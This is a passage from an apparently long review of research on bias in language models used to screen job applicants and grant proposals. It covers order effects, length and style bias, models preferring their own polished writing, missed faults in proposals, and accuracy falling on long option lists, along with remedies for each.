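If two candidates are equally good, picking whoever stands first is arbitrary but does not lower the quality of the selection. The damage is greater if the model would otherwise have separated them. To tell these cases apart, Yin and colleagues present each pair equally often in both orders, once at a temperature of 0, where the model's answers barely vary, and once at a temperature of 1, where they do. They distinguish three outcomes:

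- *Robust preference*: the same candidate wins in both orders at temperature 0, and wins more than half of the comparisons at temperature 1.
- *Fragile preference*: position decides at temperature 0, but one candidate wins more than half of the comparisons at temperature 1.
- *Indifference*: position decides at temperature 0, and each candidate wins half of the comparisons at temperature 1.

"Preference" here means only a pattern in the picks. The paper's worked example shows how randomness can reveal one. Suppose a model picks as if candidate A were worth 5 and candidate B 5.1, with a bonus of 0.2 for being listed first. A wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when listed first, and B wins by 5.3 to 5 when listed first. If both orders are used equally often, each candidate wins half the time, and the results don't show B's small lead.

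Suppose we now add random noise to the first candidate's value, with every amount between −0.4 and 0.4 equally likely. When A is first, A wins unless the noise is below −0.1, so A's probability of winning is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. When B is first, B wins unless the noise is below −0.3, so B's probability of winning is 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%. Averaged over both orders, B wins (37.5% + 87.5%)/2 = 62.5% of the time, so the preference for B is now visible.

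The method depends on the right amount of noise. In the same example, noise of ±0.1 or less never outweighs the bonus, so repeating the test never reveals B's lead. B's share peaks at 67% with noise of ±0.3 and drops to 55% with noise of ±1. So a share of 55% may mean that two candidates are nearly equal, or only that the temperature was high.

Yin and colleagues ran 600 comparisons on each of twelve résumé pairs at temperature 1 and found a statistically significant preference in five. The clearest was in Llama's Mediocre pair, where one résumé won 66% of the time. In these five cases, order effects can make a model choose the candidate it picks less often overall, rather than just break a tie.

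The other seven pairs may not be cases of indifference. In the main experiment, one position won at least 99% of comparisons for four of the seven combinations of model and quality level, even at temperature 1. A position bonus that strong produces a 50–50 split whether or not the candidates differ, as in the example with too little noise.

### More models and other decisions

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested 22 models on pairs of CVs for 70 professions. Language models wrote the CVs and the job descriptions. Of 30,690 valid choices, 63.5% went to the candidate listed first. Twenty-one of the 22 models favoured the first candidate by a statistically significant margin. The exception, the reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favoured the second. The models chose women 56.9% of the time, so position again had a larger effect than gender.

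This seems to conflict with the results of Yin and colleagues, in which later positions usually won. The quality of the CVs may explain the difference. Rozado asked for realistic, professional CVs and did not ask for weak ones, so most of the candidates were probably strong. GPT-4o-mini, which both studies tested, favoured the first candidate in Rozado's study and among the Best résumés in Yin and colleagues' study. But Rozado did not vary quality on purpose, so this explanation is a guess.

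If the first position wins 63.5% of the time, the second wins 36.5%, so being listed first raises an applicant's chance of beating an evenly matched rival by 27 percentage points. Swapping the order would change who is chosen in at least 27% of pairs, because the first position's lead can only come from pairs in which whoever is listed first wins in both orders. By comparison, the effect of one case on the next among US asylum judges was at most 3.3 percentage points.

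In a second study, reported in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) gave 20 models a wider set of decisions. In twelve scenarios, being selected led to a good outcome, such as a promotion, asylum, priority in medical triage or the only available organ for transplant. Across 23,983 of these choices, the models selected the first-listed person 57.2% of the time. In twelve other scenarios, being selected led to a bad outcome, such as a layoff or an eviction, and the order effect was much weaker or absent.

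Asking a model whom to reject might therefore produce less order bias than asking whom to accept. The experiment does not establish this, because the documents differed as well as the questions. A funder could test it by asking a model both questions about the same proposals.

### Finding one good candidate among fifteen

In whole-list ranking, position can matter in more complicated ways. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, used lists of 15 real résumés from a recruitment platform. Each list had one résumé that recruiters had approved for the job and 14 that the researchers drew at random from those with no link to that job. They moved the matching résumé through all 15 positions and kept the others in the same order.

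The score is 1 if the model ranks the matching résumé first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, 1/3 if third, and so on, averaged over many lists. Random ranking would score about 0.22. A small model, ChatGLM3-6B, did well when the matching résumé stood first and much worse when it stood further down, but it scored only 0.23 overall. Because it ranked almost at random, its order effect is weak evidence about better models. Stronger evidence comes from GLM-4-Plus, a commercial model with more than 100 billion parameters, which scored 0.78 overall but still did worse when the matching résumé was in the middle of the list than at either end.

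Part of the effect came from labels. The prompt labelled the résumés "A" to "O" in order, so the first was always "A". After training the small model on the recruitment task, Du and Liu shuffled the labels separately from the résumés. The advantage of the first position disappeared, which showed that the label "A" had caused most of it. Rozado found a similar but small effect. When he replaced names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models picked A 52.3% of the time. Random codes would be easy to use and would avoid suggesting an order.

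Shuffling the labels did not remove the effect of position. The trained model's score still varied by 0.208 between its best and worst positions. Du and Liu then redesigned the model to process the résumés mostly separately, with only ten tokens at the start of each one able to draw on the others. The redesigned model also numbers the words of each résumé as if it came straight after the job advertisement, so every résumé starts at the same position. The variation between positions fell to 0.014.

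This is the best result any of these studies reports for a whole list, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have. Another of Du and Liu's methods, which anyone can use, is to sort the résumés by similarity to the job advertisement before the model ranks them. Sorting raised the small model's score from 0.23 to 0.39 and GLM-4-Plus's from 0.778 to 0.787. However, it works by exploiting the order effect, giving the better positions to applicants whose wording happens to resemble the advertisement's.

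Longer lists are not immune, since *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds early positions winning in lists of up to 160 options.

### Has the effect shrunk in newer models?

The order has changed the choice in some models and on some tasks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on pairs of chatbot answers in March and April 2026 and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.3 for GPT-5.4, which did worse than GPT-4o, a 2024 model with a gap of 4.5. The ten models in the newest group averaged 3.6 points and the other eleven averaged 6.2, though much of that difference came from one small model, Qwen 3 8B, which had a gap of 19.2.

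Order can affect individual choices even when each position wins about half the time overall, because opposite effects can cancel out. In the résumé pairs of Yin and colleagues, Llama chose the first résumé 82%, 83%, 8% and 0% of the time at the four levels of quality. The average is 43%, only 7 points from an even split, but the position favoured at each level won 89% of all comparisons. The share of pairs in which a swap changes the winner is a better measure of order effects than the average win rate of one position.

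The effect of order on the same model can also differ greatly from one test to another. Norman and colleagues found a gap of only 0.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Yin and colleagues gave this model pairs of similar colours and asked which would suit a child's room better. It chose the first colour 91% of the time among the most suitable colours and 2% among the least suitable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Norman and colleagues found a gap of 4.1 points. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of texts, that model's verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in 142 pairs, and it favoured the second summary only slightly.

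The effect of order probably depends largely on how close the options are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compared model verdicts with teachers' judgments of which texts are easier for students, and found position bias mostly in close pairs. Bias in close pairs matters for selection because the candidates near a cut-off, whose outcomes are in doubt, are close to one another.

Tests that force a choice between similar texts still produce high rates of reversal. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the model (GPT-OSS-120B was lowest and DeepSeek-V3.1 highest). @LechMazur (2026) ran a very hard test, with pairs of lightly edited versions of one story, and the median model changed its pick in 45% of decisive cases. GPT-5.4 did worst, at 66%, even with its reasoning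 set to "high". Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off, so their results can't show whether it helps, but the GPT-5.4 result suggests that it doesn't eliminate reversals.

The most recent evidence on job applicants comes from *Can AI Judge You?*, in which Roy, Majumdar and Deb (November 2026) tested four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They started with a suitable résumé for each of 14 jobs and made versions of it by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three desirable ones. Each comparison therefore had a known right answer, unlike the closely matched pairs that Yin and colleagues and Rozado used.

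All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it was listed second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and these two picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it was listed first. Because the models could also declare a tie, this does not necessarily mean that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, as Roy and colleagues infer. It is still a serious error if a stronger candidate loses or ties more often than not because of position.

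When models were given four résumés in all 24 possible orders, they chose the strongest one most often overall. They chose it most often when it was listed last, and less often the closer it was to the top, so the earlier advice that "first is best" would have failed with these models. An organisation cannot assume that it knows the direction or size of the effect without testing its own model on the kind of files it handles.

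### What shuffling can fix

Putting the files in random order keeps the order effect from consistently favoring the same applicants, as it can when the order is fixed, such as alphabetically. Suppose an applicant competes for ten jobs, each time against one evenly matched rival, and the model's order effect is as large as the average in Rozado's hiring study. The applicant can expect to win 6.35 of the ten jobs if always listed first and 3.65 if always listed second. With random order, every applicant can expect to win five.

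A single shuffle gives every candidate the same chance of a favourable position, and it stops the same people from losing every time. It does not make any one decision more accurate. In the example with candidates worth 5 and 5.1, whichever candidate is listed first still wins every time when there is no noise, so after a shuffle the better candidate wins only half the time. Yin and colleagues object that randomising the order merely randomises who benefits.

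They also object to averaging over several orders, arguing that a strong order effect gives all the candidates equal scores. This is true at temperature 0, where the example gives each candidate one win however often it is repeated, but not once there is enough noise. With the example's noise of ±0.4, averaging gives the following results.

| Comparisons | B wins more often | Tie | A wins more often |
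|---|---|---|---|
| One in each order | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Ten in each order | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Fifty in each order | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it sounds. Rozado recommends averaging over repeated evaluations in random orders. Yin and colleagues recommend querying the model many times at a higher temperature, and their test uses both orders equally often, which amounts to averaging over orders with some randomness added. They say averaging cannot reliably correct the bias, but this holds for a model whose answers never vary or whose order effect is overwhelming, not in general.

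Comparing each pair of candidates in both orders also cancels out any bonus for being listed first, because each candidate receives it exactly once. This works whatever the size of the bonus, and even if it is negative, so nobody needs to know which position the model favours for candidates of a given quality.

A cheaper alternative is to estimate the order effect and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) describes how a statistical model of paired comparisons can include a term for it:

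log(p / (1 − p)) = quality of first − quality of second + order effect

where *p* is the probability that the first candidate wins. If the order effect is the same for every pair, a sample of swapped comparisons is enough to estimate it, and most pairs need only one order. The results of Yin and colleagues argue against relying on a single term, because the effect changed direction between strong and weak candidates. One average value would correct some pairs too much and others in the wrong direction.

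Trying every order of a whole list is impractical, since 15 files can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion ways. But 15 orders are enough to put each file in every position once, if each new order is made by moving the last file of the previous one to the front. This cancels any fixed bonus for a position but not the effect of neighbours, because each file nearly always follows the same other file. It is therefore better to repeat the process from several random starting orders.

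A procedure that gives no position an advantage on average can still leave individual rankings unstable. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026), a study of product and content recommendation, found that evening out the advantage of different positions did not necessarily make the model's preferences between pairs stable or its rankings consistent. How much a person's result varies between orders shows how much it still depends on luck. Averaging over more orders reduces that luck, and a later section gives a formula for comparing extra orders with extra runs of the same order.

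Shuffling the list also doesn't remove biases based on what a file contains. If a model favours women or the name Christopher Taylor, that preference remains after averaging over different orders, and is easier to see.

The extra computation may be the main obstacle. Du and Liu point out that each new order means processing every long résumé again. An organisation can limit this by using a few orders for the whole list and many more for the candidates close to the cut-off. If two candidates near the cut-off each still win half of their comparisons after many trials in both orders, the comparisons provide no usable basis for choosing between them, and a person should decide or draw lots.

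## Do longer or better-presented files rank higher?

Shuffling evens out the effect of position, but each file keeps its own length and style wherever it stands. Suppose a résumé contains the line "Managed a team of six." The applicant could rewrite it in three ways:

- *More words, same facts*: "Was responsible for the day-to-day management of a team consisting of six people."
- *More evidence*: "Managed a team of six and cut delivery times by a fifth."
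- *Different style*: "Led a six-person team."

A longer or better-written file is a reason to rank an applicant higher only if it adds evidence, unless good writing is part of the job. *Length bias* occurs when a file's length, rather than its content, raises or lowers its rank.

To test whether a model favors longer or better-presented files, an experimenter has to rewrite the same file at a different length or in another style, check that the facts are unchanged, and see whether the result changes. Comparing long and short files from different applicants cannot reveal length bias, because experienced applicants have more to report.

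### Why length is hard to isolate

It is hard to vary a file's length while keeping its facts fixed. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated system that writes two versions of a file, meant to differ in one attribute, and checks whether a model's decision changes. Three of the attributes the system proposed for hiring concerned length or wordiness. GPT-5.2 judged whether the pairs differed only as intended. The researchers required 75% of pairs to pass, but only 10%, 28% and 48% did for these three attributes, so they dropped all three.

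The longer versions included new duties and achievements, while the shorter ones left out some of the originals. Even shortening single sentences removed information. In one résumé, a line about using children's literature to teach reading, writing and grammar was cut to "used children's literature".

Style was easier to isolate in shorter documents, such as loan applications. Making the applications more formal raised the approval rate by 3.3 percentage points with Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points with Gemma 3 27B, two open-weight models from 2025.

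### Do recent models favour longer résumés?

Early studies of how models judge text in general suggested that they favour longer answers. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, cites 2023 work by Saito and colleagues on this "verbosity bias".

Recent models show no such clear preference when they assess résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 4,100 résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore. When the models scored résumés one at a time, longer résumés scored slightly lower with every model. The correlation averaged −0.11, so length accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores. In head-to-head comparisons, the correlation between length and winning averaged −0.02 and ranged from −0.20 for GPT-5.2 to 0.12 for Gemini 3 Pro.

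These correlations do not prove that length has no effect. The résumés were for different jobs, so length may be related to how well the candidates matched the jobs. The head-to-head figure is even weaker evidence. Each comparison set a résumé with an added section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies against the same résumé without it. The version with the added section was always longer, so a general preference for longer résumés would have raised every win rate without creating a correlation.

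The extended versions won about 56% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the type of job and the ethnic group that the added details suggested. The added content could explain this, since membership of a robotics club may be evidence of an applicant's skills. In a smaller test with four models, Tan and colleagues added only a line listing languages. GPT-5-mini picked the extended résumé 89% of the time when the line listed languages associated with Chinese Singaporeans, while Mistral Small 3.2 did so about 51% of the time. None of the jobs required a particular language, but the line still added information about the applicant's skills.

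These results cover only résumés and may not hold for patient notes or grant proposals. In one grant study, covered in a later section, model scores agreed better with reviewers' scores when the model read summaries instead of full texts.

### The same qualifications, presented differently

A test of presentation is more informative if one candidate is known to be better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of résumés in which one candidate was stronger, and found that many models did not consistently select that candidate. Chen and Xiao (September 2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, used the same basic design and also varied the presentation.

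They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of jobs and the skills they require, and invented six candidates for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. The candidates differed in skills, years of experience and achievements. Each had an original résumé in bullet points and four altered versions:

- *Verbosity* added redundant summary language around the same facts.
- *Structure* turned the bullet points into paragraphs.
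- *AI polish* made the prose more fluent without adding skills.
- *Layout* imitated the jumbled text that software can produce when it extracts a résumé from a file.

An automatic check rejected five of the 510 résumés for omitting a required fact or adding an unsupported skill. It could not detect whether a polished sentence made the same achievement sound more impressive.

The models scored each résumé separately. Validity here is the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher, with ties counted as failures. The flip rate is the share of all pairs whose result changed when both résumés were altered in the same way.

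| System | Validity | Flip rate | Highest possible share of pairs fully reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 30% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 41% | 19% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61% | 31% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 46% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 38% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 29% | 12% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 49% | 4% | under 1% |

Chen and Xiao say that Llama 3.1 "reverses" 29.6% of decisions, but their formula also counts changes between a win and a tie, in either direction. The last column comes from the rank correlations they report. Kendall's tau between Llama's rankings before and after the changes averaged 0.755. Tau falls by twice the share of pairs that swap order, so at most (1 − 0.755)/2 = 12% of pairs can have swapped. Most of the reversals must therefore have involved ties. A candidate can still miss the cut-off because of a new tie, but a tie is a smaller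 error than ranking the weaker candidate higher.

A model can pass on validity and still fail on stability because rewriting the résumés can change which pairs it ranks correctly without changing how many. If a model ranks 78 of 100 pairs correctly, and the rewrites make 15 correct results wrong and 15 wrong results correct, it still ranks 78 pairs correctly, but 30 outcomes have changed. By contrast, BM25, a traditional search method that counts matching words, hardly ever changed a result, partly because the rewrites kept most of the key phrases, but it put the stronger candidate ahead in only about half of the pairs.

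Prompt format also affected the two measures differently. Switching Gemma from a plain prompt to the chat format it was trained on doubled its validity, from 29% to 58%, but raised its flip rate from 36% to 46%.

Extra words were the least disruptive change for Qwen2.5, the only model with results broken down by type of change. Its flip rate was 25% for extra words, 38% for structure, 40% for AI polish and 47% for layout. An employer could reduce the layout problem by checking that its software extracts each résumé's text correctly.

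The study used invented résumés and small models from 2024. It reports no control in which a model scored the same résumés twice, so some of the flips may be ordinary variation between runs. The study also altered both candidates' résumés in the same way, so it shows that presentation matters, but not how much an applicant gains by polishing a résumé when a rival does not.

### Résumés written by a language model

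Xu and colleagues tested that advantage on 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its text. Each model then saw its own summary and the human one, in random order, and picked the one it judged stronger.

The larger models picked their own summary almost every time. To allow for differences in quality, Xu and colleagues compared the two summaries of each résumé in a regression that controlled for word count, vocabulary, tone and other features. For GPT-4o, the remaining advantage of its own summary had a coefficient of 2.305, which corresponds to odds of about ten to one (e^2.305 ≈ 10). GPT-4o would therefore still pick its own summary in 10/11, or 91%, of otherwise similar pairs. Xu and colleagues report this as a bias of 82%, which is the 91% minus the 9% of pairs in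 which it would pick the other summary. Across the five largest models, the bias ranged from 67% to 82%.

This first test compared content as well as style. A summary written from the whole résumé can include skills that the applicant's own summary left out, and the judge saw only the summaries. One applicant's own summary emphasised a friendly attitude and problem solving, while GPT-4o's added languages, a degree and several past jobs.

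Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the models only polished the human-written summaries, with instructions to keep every fact and stay close to the original length. The table shows how often each model picked its own version.

| Judge | New summary | New summary, adjusted | Polished summary | Polished summary, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 91% | 90% | 74% |
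| GPT-4-turbo | 97% | 83% | 96% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 89% | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98% | 89% | 90% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 86% | 95% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 64% | 75% | 63% |

The models strongly prefer polished text, but only partly because they favour their own writing. When GPT-4o compared its own polished summaries with those of DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B, it picked the other model's about three-quarters of the time. GPT-4o, at least, seems to favour prose that reads like a language model's, whichever model wrote it. DeepSeek-V3, however, did prefer its own summaries to those of both other models.

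To estimate the effect on shortlists, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, each with one summary written by a human and one by the judging model, and the model chose four of the ten summaries for interview. The paper describes the model-written summaries as 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the highest figures in sales and accounting. These figures are percentage-point gaps, so the relative advantage is larger. If the percentages are shares of the four places, a 60-point gap means that model-written summaries took 3.2 places on average, four times the 0.8 taken by human ones. A 23-point gap means about 2.5 places against 1.5.

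The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because every candidate appeared twice and the two versions differed only in their writing. In a real pool, differences in qualifications would decide some of the places. Like order effects, the advantage matters most among closely matched applicants.

Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the summary lowered the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B. Having two very small Llama models vote alongside the main one lowered it to 30% and 23%, respectively. However, much of the improvement from voting may come from randomness. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would halve the bias, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o, and would also weaken the main model's ability to pick the better candidate. None of the measured features of the summaries explained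 much about the picks of the smaller of the two models, so it chose almost as if by coin toss.

### Faults that models miss in proposals

If models reward good presentation, they might also criticise poor presentation. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested this on six real proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI. They planted 42 kinds of fault, one at a time, and had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from 2025, review each altered proposal. Three other models judged whether each review identified the fault.

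| Type of fault | Example | Clearly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | Changing what the call asks for | 41% |
| Funding | Removing the justification for costs | 29% |
| Timeline | Squeezing tasks into too little time | 21% |
| Impact | Replacing key partners with irrelevant ones | 14% |
| Competency | Removing evidence of the team's skills | 8% |
| Clarity | Removing the explanations of acronyms | 6% |

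The overall detection rate was 21.2%, with half credit for partial answers. The relatively good result for fit with the call is little evidence of how well models read proposals, because Thorne and colleagues planted those faults in the call documents.

The clarity faults affected both style and evidence. Some removed linking phrases such as "to bridge the gap", and the model never detected those removals. Others replaced a precise statement, such as 1,250 participants in 15 countries, with "many participants across several countries". A reviewer should object to that change because the numbers are evidence. Thorne and colleagues suggest that models fill in missing information from context instead of treating its absence as a weakness.

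Section-by-section reviews caught 99 of 675 clarity faults, while reviews of the whole proposal in one prompt caught 6 of 674. A third method, in which the model played five reviewers with different priorities and a chair combined their views, used far more computation but did no better overall than a single review of the whole proposal.

Section-by-section scores were also more reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for whole-proposal reviews and 0.11 for the five-reviewer method. At 0.14, most of the variation in scores is noise, so a single fault is unlikely to have a visible effect on one score.

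These findings are compatible with the strong preference for polished résumés. Xu and colleagues made models choose between two summaries of the same career, so a small difference in style could decide the result. Thorne and colleagues asked for comments on a long document and recorded whether the comments mentioned one particular flaw. A model may well pick the clearer of two proposals without being able to point out what is unclear in the other. But Thorne and colleagues tested only one small model on six computer science proposals, so the low detection rates may not hold for larger or newer models.

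### Human readers reward polish too

There is good evidence that recruiters also prefer well-written résumés, so an employer might argue that a model with the same preference is no worse. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, which found that algorithmic help with writing résumés improved the writing and increased hiring. Thorne and colleagues consulted experienced EPSRC reviewers, who complained about dense text and unexplained acronyms and said that clear organisation and examples made a proposal easier to follow.

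Clear writing can also be evidence of merit. A proposal that explains its method well may come from a team that has thought it through, and many jobs involve writing. But this evidence is weaker when any applicant can quickly get fluent prose from a chatbot.

The models also seem to prefer their own summaries more than human readers do. Xu and colleagues had people compare some of the summaries without knowing who had written them. Even when these readers judged the human-written summary better, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently picked their own. This part of the study was small, with three people judging 30 pairs for each model.

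Recruiters vary in what they like, so an applicant whose style puts off one may appeal to the next. But if many employers use the same model, the same applicants lose out each time, and applying for more jobs doesn't help them much.

### Correcting scores for length

If longer files do score higher, an organisation could try to subtract the effect. It would rewrite a sample of files at several lengths with the same facts, score every version, and fit

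score = level of the file + b × log₂(number of words)

Each file has its own constant level, so the model estimates *b* only from differences between versions of the same file. Because the model uses the logarithm of length, each doubling adds *b*, whether a file grows from 200 to 400 words or from 400 to 800.

Suppose padding a file to twice its length raises its score by 0.2 on average, so *b* is 0.2. Applicant A scores 7.0 with 800 words, and applicant B scores 6.4 with 400. Correcting A's score to 400 words gives 6.8, so A still leads by 0.4.

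The correction subtracts too much if the organisation estimates *b* from the applicants' original files instead of rewritten ones. Stronger candidates often have more to say, so their files are both longer and better. If files twice as long score 0.6 higher on average, the correction subtracts 0.6 from A's score and leaves the two applicants tied at 6.4. Padding accounted for only 0.2 of that difference, so the correction also removes the 0.4 that A earned through real evidence.

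Rewriting does not fully solve the problem, because the longer versions may contain new achievements, as Arcuschin and colleagues found. If they do, the estimate of *b* is too high, and the correction again penalises applicants for having more to report. A single value of *b* may also be right on average but wrong for some files, just as a single correction for order fails when the order effect differs between strong and weak candidates.

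Controlling the length and format before anyone applies is often simpler. A form with fixed questions and word limits leaves less room for padding, although applicants can still polish their answers. An organisation can also use software to extract the relevant facts from each file into a standard table, then rank the tables. Chen and Xiao included a scoring rule of this kind, which counted matching skills, tasks and years of experience. It ranked every unequal pair correctly and never changed a result, but only because they had built the candidates from those same facts. Real files are messier, and any strength the extraction misses will not count, so someone should check a sample of the tables against the original files.

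## Does the ranking get worse as the list grows?

Most hiring tests use short lists. Roy and colleagues gave their models four résumés at a time, and *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) used three freelancer profiles. Real pools are much larger. A single opening for an assistant professor can draw well over a hundred applications, according to *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026). If a model chooses less well from a long list, a test with four résumés will overstate its reliability in practice.

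The problem mainly affects ranking the whole list in one prompt, because when a model scores files one at a time or compares two, the prompt stays the same length however many people apply.

### From five options to 640

Lin, Seth and colleagues tested the effect of list size in *Overwhelmed by Choice*. They gave each model a question and a numbered list with one right option, and lengthened the list from 5 options to 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. The tasks included choosing a hospital patient's diagnosis, finding the passage relevant to a question, and categorizing a scientific paper. The open models came from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families. For diagnosis, the researchers also tried lists of 320 and 640 options and added GPT-5.4, a strong commercial model.

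| Model | Task | 5 options | 160 options | 320 options | 640 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Diagnosis | 98.5% | 77.5% | 68.0% | 49.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Diagnosis | 85.0% | 9.0% | | about 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Passages | 99.3% | 91.2% | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Passages | 95.3% | 62.2% | | |
| Phi-4-mini | Passages | 88.0% | 28.7% | | |

Accuracy fell on every task as the list grew, but by very different amounts. Qwen3-30B lost only 8 points on the passages, but was right only about 9% of the time when choosing among 640 diagnoses. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, far more often than the 1 in 640 expected from guessing. But a hospital that had tested it with five options would not have seen the drop.

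Lin and colleagues also asked two of the smaller models to reason step by step, to criticise their own answers, or to compare the options two at a time. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but none stopped it from falling as the list grew.

### How the choice goes wrong

The researchers scored each option by the logarithm of the probability that the model would answer with that option's number. They subtracted the best wrong option's score from the right option's score. This margin shrank as the list grew, and by 160 options on the passage task it was negative for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini, meaning that on average a wrong option scored higher. The margin shrank mostly because the right option's score fell sharply, while the best wrong option's score stayed fairly steady.

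Lin and colleagues conclude that the model loses confidence in the right answer and that the wrong answers do not become more competitive, but the scores alone can't establish this. The scores are probabilities that sum to one, so adding answers to the list lowers the right answer's score even if the model rates it as highly as before. The best wrong answer's score should fall by the same amount unless a stronger wrong answer has joined the list, so if it stays steady, the wrong answers may have become more competitive.

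The models also picked more often from near the top of the list as it grew, although the right answers were evenly spread. With 160 diagnoses, Llama 3.1 8B made 81% of its picks from the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%.

To see how this happens, the researchers took a list without the right option and noted which wrong option scored highest. They then inserted the right option at different places in the list. The later it appeared, the less often it replaced that wrong option as the top scorer, though some stronger models recovered slightly when it came last.

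Lin and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell with longer lists simply because the prompts were longer. They kept the number of options fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. Accuracy changed little or rose on the passage task. On the diagnosis task it fell by at most 8.5 points, far less than when they added options. This control is incomplete, because 160 diagnoses take up about 18,600 tokens, more than twice as much as the added text. The paper classification task is better evidence that prompt length alone doesn't explain the decline, because its 160 options took up only about 1,400 tokens and accuracy still fell.

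The second control tested whether the models simply preferred low numbers. The researchers numbered the options in reverse, so the first ones had the highest numbers, and the models still favoured the top of the list. By contrast, Du and Liu found that the label "A" caused most of the first résumé's advantage in the small model they tested.

### Adding options that should not matter

If Anna is a stronger applicant than Ben, adding a hundred unsuitable applicants should not change that. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this principle on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev had to label short texts, such as customers' questions to a bank. The researchers kept the right label and its strongest rival in every list and added as many as 253 others.

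The odds between the two labels shifted more with each doubling of the list. With 253 unrelated labels added, they typically changed by a factor of about 2.8 in either direction, after allowing for differences between runs. That is enough to turn even odds into roughly 73 to 27. On average, the shift lowered the odds of the right label. Overall accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 81.4%, because most choices were easy. On close choices, it fell from 72.9% to 62.7%.

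Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed the effect almost completely, much as scoring files one at a time would. But this method was 8.7 points less accurate overall, and with 128 labels its accuracy was 69%, compared with 85% when the model saw the whole list. Seeing the alternatives evidently helps the model choose, but it also makes the result depend on what else is in the list.

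Newer models have trouble with long lists too. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on legal examination questions with 4, 8, 16 or 32 options. Each model saw each question with its options in eight different orders. All eight models were less accurate with 32 options than with 4, and changed their answers more often when the order changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed its answer at least once on 65% of the 32-option questions. However, the longer lists belonged to different questions, which may have been harder.

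### One right answer, or people who differ by degrees

In all these tests only one option is right, but applicants differ by degrees and several may be good choices. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *ConFit v3* when they trained a model on real recruitment data. Many résumés that counted as wrong answers looked stronger than the accepted one. They think this was often because those candidates had never applied for the job.

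A model that fails to find the one right diagnosis among 160 might still put 160 applicants in roughly the right order. It might also do worse, since applicants are often more alike than diagnoses. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of emergency patients or households in need of housing to be ranked, and the rankings grew steadier as the number rose. But the model compared them in pairs, so it never had to read a long list.

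An employer could easily test the effect of list length directly. It could take 20 applicants whose order a panel has agreed on, have the model rank them alone and then in pools of 50, 100 and 200, and check whether the model still puts those 20 in the same order.

### Staged selection

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. In *staged selection*, the model picks one option from each small group, and the winners go into new groups until one remains. In the second, the model chooses from the whole list several times, each time in a different random order, and then chooses among those picks.

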